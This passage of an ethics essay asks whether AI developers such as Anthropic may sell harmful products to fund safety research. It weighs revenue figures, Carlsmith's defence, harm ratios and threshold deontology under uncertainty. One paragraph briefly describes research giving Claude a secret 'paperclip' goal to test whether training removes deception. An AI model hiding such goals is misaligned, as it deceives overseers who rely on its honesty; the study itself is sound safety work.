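2. The company uses these for safety research and to press for better rules.
3. If it stopped selling, less careful rivals would lead the field.
4. So the world is safer if the company sells its models than if it doesn't.
5. So the company may sell them despite the harm they do.

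Anthropic has put forward versions of the first three steps. In 2023 it said that a major reason it exists is that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a project of that kind from the same year, in which a researcher wanted to give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. It is hard to learn from a weak model whether a strong one can hide its aims.

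Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes the company's size will help him steer the industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports the company's argument that pausing alone would mainly change who leads.

The first four steps are claims that evidence could support or undermine. The fifth is a moral conclusion that doesn't follow from them without further argument. The surgeon, too, could truthfully say that more people will live if he operates.

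### What the sales pay for

To check the first two steps, we would want to know what share of a company's revenue goes to safety research. Anthropic hasn't published that figure. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gave no figure for spending on safety research and described the returns on it as unclear.

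The nearest published figure is for computing power, one of the measures covered in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. News reports also give a figure of 12 per cent but disagree about what it measures. Mint describes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems drive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing, which is not a measure of safety work.

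From the 6 per cent we can work out a rough ceiling. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If that July week was typical, and if every dollar of computing had gone to research, safety work would have used

0.06 × $8.95 billion ≈ $540 million,

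or about 3.3 per cent of revenue. The real figure for computing is probably well below this, because much of the computing power runs models for paying customers. But the sum leaves out researchers' salaries, and the company itself cautions that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model does, as a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), notes. So a small share of computing doesn't prove a small effort.

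Whether sales paid for the earlier research is also debatable. Anthropic made its first operating profit in April to June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Before that, customers paid less than it cost to run the business, and investors covered the difference. The company could fairly reply that investors put up the money because they expected sales. But then the research depends on a promise of growth, which the company has to keep growing to honour.

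Spending money on safety research doesn't show that the research works, and a developer is poorly placed to judge its own results. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey on the use of the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. A poorly supported conclusion can still be true, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a report that outsiders could criticise. It also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

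### "Rivals would do it anyway"

The third step often combines two different claims. One is that a rival would do the same harm if the company left the market. This doesn't excuse the company, as the case of the SS officer Franz showed. The other is that a rival would take the lead and handle dangerous technology less carefully. If that is true, keeping that rival out of the lead is a benefit of the company's presence and should be included in the calculation.

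But a company that makes this kind of argument has to apply it to its good works as well. If the example firm closed, its researchers would find other jobs, and some would carry on with the same research. If they managed three-quarters of it elsewhere, the firm would be adding only a quarter of the benefit:

0.25 × 8,000 lives = 2,000 lives.

It would be inconsistent to say that somebody else would have caused the arrests but that nobody else would have done the research.

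The company may also speed up the race. In 2023, Anthropic warned that research meant to improve safety must not hasten the release of dangerous technology. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in 2026, says that handing more AI development to AI systems "is speeding up our work". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the public version of the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. But Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Nobody seems to have produced a credible estimate of whether the company has, on balance, brought dangerous systems closer.

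Rivals may not be as determined to carry on as the argument assumes. In September 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to slow down automated AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their statement, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Endorsing a statement commits a company to very little. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected new rules, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would set a safe pace by themselves. Still, if several leading companies say they would rather go slower, each can less easily use the others as an excuse for going fast.

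A company that sincerely relies on this excuse could promise to stop if certain rivals did, and say how it would check that they had. Anthropic has partly done this by saying that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and that someone would have to verify it. If Anthropic named the rivals and the conditions, it would be making a commitment that others could hold it to.

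### A candid defence by someone who joined

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually frank version of the argument in November 2025, as he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in destroying it. He says nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe, and no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

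He joined anyway because he thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation. An AI company can study the most advanced models, publish frightening results, set an example of good practice and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh what it adds to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. When he imagines today's industry without Anthropic, it looks worse to him. He adds in a footnote that anyone imagining this should also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, the same correction the example firm had to make for its researchers.

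Carlsmith does not think that new medicines or economic growth currently justify the danger of building superintelligence. He thinks the only justification that could work is that somebody else will build it anyway, and he warns that people can use this as a cover for wanting to take part. One might object that Anthropic should stop, since that is the rule it wants every developer to follow. He replies that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's stopping would not make them stop. He does want governments and companies to restrain all developers together, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should stop even if others continue.

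He discusses deontology more briefly, in footnotes. He separates whether a job at a harmful company does good from whether it is permissible to take it. On the first question, he says an employee normally strengthens whatever the company is doing, but some employees push it in a better direction. On the second, he reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly, and leaves the full argument for elsewhere. He also thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too purist about safety work that might speed up AI.

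An intuition about particular colleagues is some evidence, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't share it. It also concerns people who take safety jobs, who may contribute little to the harm their employer does, so the employer can't use their defence to justify its own decisions. Carlsmith has disclosed that he planned to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being and that they could bias him. He defends taking part in an industry that he wants the world to restrain, which is a much weaker claim than that safety research excuses whatever an AI company does.

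### Whether commercial pressure wears down the safety aim

Carlsmith is wary of any defence that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. Critics think the prospect of much smaller losses already influences the company. They point to the commitment to pause that it dropped in February 2026, and to some early investors who say they understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did advance it. Some employees remember the earlier restraint as a priority at the time rather than a promise.

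Critics can also cite the draft prospectus, which says that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, and that the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus. But thezvi also finds that the public version plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

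Anthropic has tried to protect itself from this pressure through its ownership. Its seven founders will together control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on important matters, which Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) describes as insulating the leaders from market forces. As a public benefit corporation, the company can also legally weigh the public good against its investors' profits. The founders can therefore refuse a profitable but dangerous project, and the delayed training run suggests that they sometimes will. These protections don't help if the founders come to want the profit, or to believe that winning is the safest course. A separate trust elects some of the directors, but thezvi says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

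Amodei also argues that safety is good for business. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he says that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. That is probably true, and it gives a developer a good reason to prevent errors that hurt its customers, but much less reason to prevent errors that hurt other people. For example, a police department will pay for face-matching software that does what its officers ask, but a man they arrest because of a false match isn't a customer.

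### A test for harmful jobs

Even if the first four steps are sound, the fifth needs a principle that connects a good overall result with permission to do harm. One attempt to supply it is 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It advises against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even when the worker expects to do more good overall, and gives five reasons:

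- The work may violate someone's rights.
- It may have hidden costs, such as damage to the worker's character, or to the reputation of her cause.
- She has probably overestimated the benefit. An option that looks exceptionally good often does so because someone made a mistake in its favour, and people are quick to believe in benefits that also bring them money, influence or status.
- She can't be certain that only consequences matter. In a survey of 931 philosophers, 24 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism and 26 per cent towards deontology.
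- There is usually a harmless job nearby that is almost as good.

For borderline cases, the guide proposes comparing a job's harms with the benefits that would not have come about otherwise. Under this test, a person should turn down the job if the benefits are smaller than the harms. If the person is highly confident that the benefits are at least 100 times larger, they plausibly outweigh other moral considerations. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times larger, it is probably best to refuse if the job would harm people as a means, harm people who have not consented, exploit a group, or be unjust.

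The guide offers 100 as a "rough impression of the literature". It suggests that people closer to consequentialism might accept a ratio of 10, while more committed deontologists might want over 1,000. If the harm is a side effect, a ratio between 2 and 5 might be enough. These figures are for cases where the sizes of the benefits and harms are known, so uncertainty about them calls for more caution.

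The guide's main example is a finance job that pays $200,000 a year, from which the worker gives $50,000 to a malaria-prevention charity. The guide estimates that the donations save about seven lives a year and do more than 50 times as much good as the job does harm. Because 50 is below the threshold of 100, the guide also considers how the job does harm. People who sold mortgages by hiding the risks deceived their customers, and no donation makes that acceptable. A trader who makes money from other professional investors is more like someone who wins at poker, because the losers understood the game and chose to play.

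The example firm appears to pass with ease. Even if a wrongful arrest is as bad as a death, 8,000 expected lives against five arrests is a ratio of 1,600. But the firm's own model may add 0.6 in a million to the risk of extinction, which would leave 3,200 lives. If other companies would also have done three-quarters of both the research and the dangerous development, the firm would be responsible for only 800 of these, and the ratio would be 160. If others would have done three-quarters of the research but none of the dangerous development, the result is

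(0.25 − 0.6)/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 lives = −2,800 lives,

so the firm would be making things worse. Nobody can say with high confidence which of these is closest to the truth, and the test demands high confidence.

The firm therefore has to answer the further questions, on which the guide's advice conflicts. The arrests are a side effect, so a ratio as low as 2 to 5 might be enough, but the people arrested never consented, so it is probably best to refuse. The guide says only that the answer depends on the situation. Its numbers are useful for identifying weak cases, such as when a firm's own estimates put the good at less than ten times the harm. They aren't enough to show that a case is strong, because nobody has derived them from anything firmer than an impression of what philosophers tend to accept.

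### Norms that no longer work

People who work on AI safety often refer to constraints as "deontological bars". Some campaigners for a pause in AI development suspect there is a bar against supporting any company in the AI race, even the most responsible. In *What Deontological Bars?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to work out what these bars are.

He starts from the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A bad leader's policies may kill thousands, but anyone who plans to shoot him is probably wrong about what would follow. Even a brilliant forecaster should obey the rule, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are, and only a rule that binds all of them is stable.

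Alexander then looks for a general principle. The first candidate is to act as you would want everyone to act. It forbids assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to disband its army, since a world without armies would be better. The second is not to be the first to break a norm that generally works. This allows Ukraine to keep its army, but it would also allow a blogger to exaggerate the merits of a good charity, because few people think there is a working norm against mild misinformation online. He settles on a third: don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others are breaking the norm and you would lose to them by keeping it. An honest blogger can survive other bloggers' exaggerations, so under this principle he has to stay honest. He thinks he should do so even if he loses 10 per cent of his subscribers, but he can't say how large a loss would justify exaggerating.

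He concludes that this principle allows people to support the more responsible AI companies. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies and investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars, so any norm against supporting them has collapsed. But he notices that the same reasoning would allow someone to become a concentration camp guard if they meant to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. He doesn't find a way to rule this out while still allowing Ukraine to keep its army.

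One way is to ask who is harmed when you stop keeping the norm. Ukraine's army is fighting an invader that broke the norm first. The guard would be harming prisoners, whose claim against being beaten doesn't lapse because other guards ignore it. The exception for broken norms makes much more sense for rules that rivals owe each other than for rights that belong to third parties. An AI developer might therefore give up a promise to release its models slowly once its competitors have abandoned theirs, if nobody else has a claim on that promise. It can't use its competitors' behaviour to justify copying private messages, because the people who wrote them are not its competitors.

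Another reply to Alexander is that a bar should depend on what the person herself believes. On this view, someone who joins an AI company breaks a bar only if she thinks it likely to cause great harm, and critics who disagree with her about the danger should argue about that instead of accusing her of breaking a rule. This is a fair point about blame, since we judge an honest mistake more gently than a knowing wrong. It is less convincing about what people may do, because someone who avoids the evidence would escape the bar. It would also restrict Carlsmith, who puts the danger at 10 percent or more, more than a colleague who has never thought about it. And it would not excuse a vendor of face-matching software that knows its customers have arrested the wrong people.

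### One firm and four avoidable arrests

If we accept the example firm's case so far, the world is safer with it than without it. That answers people who want the firm to close, but not the four people a year whom the police would not have arrested if the firm had adopted the reforms. They want it to do the same business more carefully.

The firm might reply that the reforms would cost $500,000 a year, and that this money would have to come out of research. If its profit is $50 million a year, all of which goes to research, the reforms would take 1 per cent of the budget. On the firm's own figures, that is worth

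0.01 × 8,000 lives = 80 lives,

which looks like a good reason to put up with four arrests.

But the firm could find the money outside its research budget, by charging police departments a little more or spending less on advertising or executive pay. It faces the choice it describes only if it has already cut everything less valuable than the freedom of four innocent people. Even then, it would cut its least promising project first, and lose fewer than 80 expected lives. If funding a good cause justified keeping the saving, it would also justify underpaying staff, cheating suppliers or evading taxes. Avoidable arrests are no better a source of funds than fraud or theft, which 80,000 Hours rules out even for people who plan to give the money away. It mentions that temptation in connection with the charges against the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

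The same guide treats Oskar Schindler as an example of someone who rightly took a terrible job. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers. He also deliberately ran his factory badly so that it produced fewer munitions. Someone who stays in a harmful business for the good he can do there should look for ways to make it less harmful, as Schindler did.

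Real developers can seldom claim that they lack the money for precautions of this size. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. It has made agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing over the coming decade, so not all of this money is spare. But a company in that position can afford to mask private people's names in its training data, or to run a dangerous test in a properly sealed environment.

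The funding argument is stronger when the only way to remove a harm is to end the product. The example firm may find that no reform will prevent its fifth arrest, and that it must either accept the risk or stop selling face-matching software. Even then, it should first ask whether revenue from its general model alone could pay for the research. If it could, the firm doesn't need the police contracts to fund that work, and would have to defend them by their public benefits, such as helping to catch criminals.

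## How large the expected benefit must be to override a right

The example firm could prevent four of its five wrongful arrests a year, and income from its general model might pay for the research without any police contracts. But suppose neither is possible, and the firm must either accept all five arrests or give up the research. Its defence then depends on the size of the benefit. People who believe in thresholds think a large enough benefit can override a right, so they have to say how large it must be and whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is enough.

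### Why fifty deaths and not forty-nine?

Few threshold deontologists give a number. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes one from Thomas Nagel, who suggested that we may deliberately kill an innocent person only if nothing else would avert a very great evil, "say the deaths of fifty innocent people". Cook also cites Michael Moore's comparison of a constraint to a dam, where bad consequences can build up behind it without making any difference until they spill over the top.

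It is hard to justify setting the threshold at one number rather than another. If a killing is permissible to prevent fifty deaths but not forty-nine, the danger to the fiftieth person makes it permissible, even though her life is worth no more than any of the others. Anthony Ellis has argued that any such number is arbitrary, as has Alexander (2000) in *Deontology at the Threshold*. Alexander suspects that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports having a threshold.

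Part of the charge is easy to answer, because many useful distinctions have blurred edges. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men plainly are bald. A threshold could likewise lie somewhere between ten deaths and ten thousand. Defenders of thresholds still have to explain why any threshold exists.

Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, starts from ordinary cases, in which the constraint against violating a right takes priority. If it does so because it is the more stringent obligation, then the duty to save a city can override it for the same reason. The threshold is the point at which the duty becomes more stringent than the constraint, so it requires no extra rule. This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds are foreign to deontology. Moore recognises that the argument needs a definition of stringency that doesn't assume the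 result, since otherwise it shows only that the stronger obligation takes priority.

Cook would find the threshold by a democratic appeal to people's ordinary moral intuitions. He expects it to differ between constraints, because we may lie to save a few lives but may not commit murder to save them. His method at least gives researchers something to measure. But it shares a weakness with any vote about rights, because people who never expect the police to arrest them by mistake may set a low threshold for arresting others.

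Alexander also complains that, once the threshold is reached, the theory treats the people it sacrifices as "expendable resources". Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, replies with two cases. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to a charity. Janik kills an innocent bystander because the detonator of a bomb is hidden inside the bystander's body, and killing him is the only way to stop the bomb from killing 10,001 people. Each saves a net 10,000 lives. We would admire Claudia for acting with pride and excitement, but we would worry about Janik if he did. He should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, guilt and anguish over an act that one still believes was necessary. For Johnson, this shows that the constraint still applies to Janik even though he may violate it.

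Johnson also argues that respect for persons *requires* a threshold. The 10,001 people are persons too, and Janik could not sincerely say he had taken them into account if no number of them could have changed his decision. An absolutist might reply that they do change his decision whenever he can save them without killing anyone. Her argument is more convincing about the need for a threshold than about where it lies, which she leaves to other work.

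A company cannot feel remorse, but it can act as a remorseful person would, for example by compensating the people it harmed and looking hard for a way to avoid repeating the harm. The example firm would be behaving like an excited Janik if it answered a man in jail by announcing how many lives it had saved in expectation.

### What people say about ratios and chances

Experiments give some idea of the results Cook's method would produce. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues told people about Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack only with a plan that kills innocent bystanders, and asked whether he should go ahead and how confident they were. When the plan killed 99 to save 100, most were confident that he should not. They were about evenly split when it killed one to save two, and most were confident that he should go ahead when it killed one to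 save 100.

Neither absolutism nor simple consequentialism explains this pattern. An absolutist would reject all three plans, and someone who wanted as few killings as possible would accept all three. Because each person answered only one question, we can't tell from the averages where anyone's threshold lies. But a mixture of pure absolutists and consequentialists should have given about the same average each time, so at least some people seem to care about the ratio.

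In a second study, the average answer hardly changed between killing one to save two, ten to save 20 and 100 to save 200, so people were responding to the ratio of saved to killed rather than the number of extra survivors. Nelkin and colleagues think this may be rational, since killing 100 to save 200 looks like making the one-for-two trade a hundred times.

These results are awkward for Cook, who thinks that a view with low thresholds hardly counts as deontology and takes Nagel's example to imply a ratio of about 50 to 1. People were already divided at 2 to 1. They were also more willing to act when the story was concrete, with a missile heading for a house, than when it was abstract, which makes their threshold an unreliable basis for deciding whom a company may harm.

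Nelkin and colleagues then varied the probabilities. When a plan would save five people for certain, people judged it the same whether it was certain to kill one bystander or had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100. The certainty of the rescue made a large difference. People generally favoured killing four to save five for certain, but opposed killing four for a 1 per cent chance of saving 500, although the expected number saved is five in both cases. They seem to multiply the harm by its probability but to demand a good chance that the rescue will work.

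They also cared about how the risk fell on the victims. They thought Harry should save two people if doing so raised four bystanders' chance of death from zero to 25 per cent, but not if it raised it from 75 to 100 per cent, though each plan adds one expected death. When choosing between plans, they preferred a 25 per cent chance of killing four bystanders to the certain death of one. Nelkin and colleagues say that deontologists have no theory yet that explains such preferences. People may value leaving everyone some hope of survival, or they may only find it easier to picture a death that is sure to happen.

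### Two rules for an uncertain benefit

A threshold deontologist can account for uncertainty in at least two ways. Let *p* be the risk reduction, *N* the number of lives at stake, and *T* the number of lives that would justify infringing the right once if saving them were certain.

- **The product rule:** the benefit overrides the right if *p* × *N* is greater than *T*.
- **The two-part rule:** the benefit overrides the right only if *N* is greater than *T* and *p* is also above some minimum.

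Suppose that *T* is 1,000 lives and the minimum for *p* is 1 per cent. The rules then give these verdicts on a single infringement:

| Benefit | Expected lives saved | Product rule | Two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving 8,000 people for certain | 8,000 | Override | Override |
| A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion | 8,000 | Override | Don't override |
| A 5 per cent chance of saving 10,000 | 500 | Don't override | Override |

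The firm's claim is in the second row. Under the product rule, its one-in-a-million chance counts as much as saving 8,000 people for certain. Under the two-part rule, the claim fails however many people a catastrophe would kill, unless the minimum probability is extremely low. The third row shows that the two-part rule isn't always stricter, though its supporters could fix that by requiring a benefit to pass both rules.

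In the two-part rule, *p* is the amount by which the developer's own work lowers the chance of extinction. People often use the chance of extinction itself instead. A developer may cite a 5 per cent chance, which sounds high enough to justify a great deal, but the example firm's work lowers that chance by only one in a million.

The product rule has the advantage of treating small chances as we usually treat them elsewhere. An engineer who strengthens a dam against a once-in-a-thousand-years flood does something worthwhile, even though the flood will probably not come in her lifetime. The rule's great weakness is that a large enough *N* can make up for any *p*. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a well-known puzzle in which an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion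 happy days of life. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but if he gives it any probability at all, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Under the product rule, a company could likewise override people's rights by describing a big enough disaster.

Nagel's wording fits the two-part rule. He thought it right to keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them was "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". If we take "extremely certain" literally, hardly any research on future dangers could justify infringing a serious right. A lower minimum for certainty would permit some research, but critics could call the choice of that minimum arbitrary too.

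### Small risks that add up

Both the benefit and the harm are uncertain. The firm's contract with one police department will probably not lead to a wrongful arrest. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem for absolute rules in cases like this in 2006. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) extends it to any theory on which one kind of reason always outweighs another.

Suppose it is always wrong to punish an innocent person, whatever the benefit. If any risk of doing so is forbidden, no court may ever convict, because no evidence is perfect. If the rule applies only when the judge is certain that the defendant is innocent, it forbids almost nothing. So an absolutist will want a limit, such as a 5 per cent chance of innocence. Now a judge has two defendants, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, and each conviction would do a great deal of good. She may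 convict either one. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8 per cent.

This is over the limit, so it seems she may not convict both. Huemer thinks this violates a principle that is very hard to give up: if you may do each of two things whether or not you do the other, then you may do both.

The example firm is in a similar position. Say it has contracts with 500 police departments, each with a 1 per cent chance of making one wrongful arrest during the year because of the software. A limit of 2 per cent on the risk from each contract would allow all of them. But the expected total is five wrongful arrests, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

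A cut-off on the benefit side causes the reverse problem. In another of Huemer's examples, you believe that a sufficiently high chance of one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. You have $20,000, and two artists need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly too low to justify a gift, but their combined chance is high enough to justify funding both. Likewise, two research projects that each lowered the probability of extinction by 0.6 percentage points would fail the two-part rule, with its minimum of 1 per cent, but the firm could get round the rule by combining them into a single programme. The product rule avoids this if we apply it to the ratio of expected lives to infringements, because combining the projects adds up their harms as well as their benefits.

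### Three ways to answer the problem

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, hold that the judge may convict both defendants. Rights belong to individuals, and on their view constraints come from the status of each person. If the evidence against each defendant is good enough, the judge wrongs neither of them, and the pair is not a further person she could wrong. They add that a state that runs criminal courts foresees that it will sometimes punish innocent people but doesn't intend it.

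This argument is persuasive about courts, which examine the evidence against each defendant. It also implies that an officer is wrong to arrest somebody on a face match alone, because he has far too little evidence about that person. But it seems too lenient on the vendor. Each person's risk of wrongful arrest was only one in 66 million, so the vendor can be almost certain that its software will not send any given person to jail. That would still be true if the software led to 50 wrongful arrests. A company that spread the risk over enough people would then never reach anyone's limit, however many people it harmed. The same worry applies to the argument in *People in Suitcases*, which also depends on each person's odds.

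In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) objects to the way all these rules account for probability, by attaching a number to a wrong and multiplying or comparing. He imagines a truck driver who could save days by cutting across farmland where children play, but the children are too short for him to see from the cab. The driver may not cut across just to sell his wheat. During harvest, the farm strictly keeps the children out, so he is very confident that the field is empty. If he is then carrying food to a famine, it seems he must drive across.

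Tenenbaum thinks that moral rules apply to what people intentionally do. On his view, the driver should not weigh each percentage point of risk against the lives he could save, though Tenenbaum agrees that a higher risk to the children could never make the drive more acceptable. Driving through a place where children play is a different act from crossing a field that the driver has good reason to think is empty. The risk changes what the driver is doing, and we can usually judge that without a number.

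On this approach, we would ask what the firm is doing when it signs its contracts. Selling one careful department a tool that produces leads is a different kind of act from running a national business that gets several innocent people jailed every year. That seems a natural way to explain why each sale can look acceptable when the business as a whole does not. But somebody still has to decide when the description changes, just as somebody has to decide when the driver is no longer confident enough that the field is empty. The approach may therefore still need a cut-off, in the description of the act rather than in the rule.

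Barrington argues that another answer, ignoring small probabilities altogether, has serious drawbacks. In one example, two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile. They must never kill civilians, but they may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he may not fire. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each building has a 0.002 chance of being hit, so she may ignore both possibilities and fire, although her test is as dangerous as his. By dividing the possibilities finely enough, a commander could ignore a risk of any size.

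People who ignore small chances also can't tell a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a far worse one. If the example firm treated one in a million as zero, it would have no reason to prefer its own research to a project that lowered the risk by one in a billion. The two-part rule can avoid this problem by ignoring small chances only when deciding whether to override someone's right. The firm can still use them to decide how to spend its own money. But the rule must also prevent Doris's trick, so anyone applying it should add up every route to the same disaster before comparing the total with the minimum.

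Barrington proposes that absolutists use what he calls Filtered Maximization. The agent first removes every option with too great an expected breach of duty, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value. For example, if the filter removed any option with more than two expected wrongful arrests a year, the firm could not keep its present arrangement, whatever its research might achieve. It would still be free to pursue its one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe through the remaining options. The proposal rightly gives both constraints and expected value a role, but it too requires a numerical threshold.

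### Checking the firm's sum

The ratio of 1,600 expected lives to each arrest follows from the firm's figure of one in a million, which we have so far taken on trust. That figure depends on at least two assumptions that may be false.

The police contracts must pay for research that would not otherwise happen. If investors would have funded it anyway, the contracts add nothing. The research must also have the effect that the firm claims. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that the money adds research and, if it does, a 1 per cent chance that the research has the claimed effect and a 99 per cent chance that it has none. The benefit is then

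8,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 8 lives,

or 1.6 per arrest. A judge might choose kinder odds, but two ordinary doubts can clearly divide a benefit by a thousand. The risk reduction is now one in a billion. In the experiments, people were already divided over killing one to save two for certain, and 80,000 Hours suggested a ratio of 100 even when nobody doubts the size of the benefit.

The firm's business may also add to the danger. If it raises the probability of extinction by two in a billion a year while the research lowers it by one in a billion, the net effect is 8 more expected deaths a year. We supposed earlier that the firm's general model adds 0.6 in a million. It would be unfair to discount the benefit and not this figure, but even a hundredth of it would be six times the reduced benefit. An estimate that discounts only the benefit or only the danger often reflects the estimator's sympathies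 more than the firm's effects.

These sums also compare two different harms. Nagel's fifty deaths were the price of killing someone, and the right not to be wrongfully arrested is less stringent than the right to life. Suppose that its threshold is lower in proportion to how bad an arrest is:

| A wrongful arrest is as bad as | Expected lives needed per arrest | Is 1.6 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One death | 50 | No |
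| A tenth of a death | 5 | No |
| A hundredth of a death | 0.5 | Yes |

So the product rule could still favour the firm, if an arrest is bad enough to matter but not too bad. There is no agreed way to weigh an arrest against other harms, and arrests differ greatly. Robert Dillon spent one night in jail, and Angela Lipps spent almost six months. It is also doubtful that thresholds must fall in proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these calculations become much harder when the harm caused and the harm prevented are of different types, as when killing one innocent person would spare a million people a headache. Few people would accept such a killing, however many headaches it prevented.

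The exchange rate matters much less for the four arrests that the firm could prevent. By the firm's own figures, the reforms would take so much money from research that it would be expected to save 80 fewer lives. Adjusting for the same two doubts reduces that loss to 0.08 lives, or 0.02 for each arrest avoided. On Nagel's scale, that loss would justify refusing the reforms only if a wrongful arrest were at most 1/2,500 as bad as a death.

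### Whether future people tip the balance

All these sums leave out people who are not yet born. *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (Floris, 2026) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who writes that if humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, and later centuries are as populous as this one, future people will outnumber those alive today by a million to one. Counting each of them fully would turn the firm's 8,000 expected lives into 8 billion. Even after discounting for the two doubts, 8 million would be left, or 1.6 million per arrest. The product rule could then justify almost anything, but the result under the two-part rule would stay the same, because a larger disaster doesn't make the firm any more likely to prevent it.

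In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such numbers are much too high. One mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over all of them. Nick Bostrom estimated that even if humanity stays on Earth with a population of a billion, it could have 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That would be right if the change applied to the total risk over the whole billion years. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a per cent chance of lasting that long, the risk in every century would have to be kept down to one or two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, so achieving Bostrom's change in the total risk would require an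 enormous cut in the risk per century.

Another mistake is to ignore all the dangers that remain. Suppose that the firm prevents an extinction this century but that every later century carries a 20 per cent risk of its own. The chance of getting through the next century is 0.8, through the next two 0.64, and so on. These chances add up to four, so humanity can expect about four more centuries. With 8 billion lives in each, the firm's one in a million adds

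1/1,000,000 × 4 × 8,000,000,000 = 32,000 future lives,

and not 8 billion. After the two doubts, 32 are left, or 6.4 per arrest. If the risk in each later century were only 1 per cent, humanity could expect 99 more centuries, and the total before the doubts would be about 800,000. A third mistake is to neglect how populations change. Thorstad says that standard demographic models give a significant chance of the population falling well below a billion, which would make these totals smaller still.

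If a developer says that we face grave dangers from many directions, its own work on one of them looks less valuable, because another danger is likely to destroy whatever that work saves. The developer can reply that the overall danger is high now but will soon fall and stay low, which would make the expected benefit much larger. But this reply depends on a forecast about thousands of centuries, and a man's arrest is a lot to justify with such a forecast.

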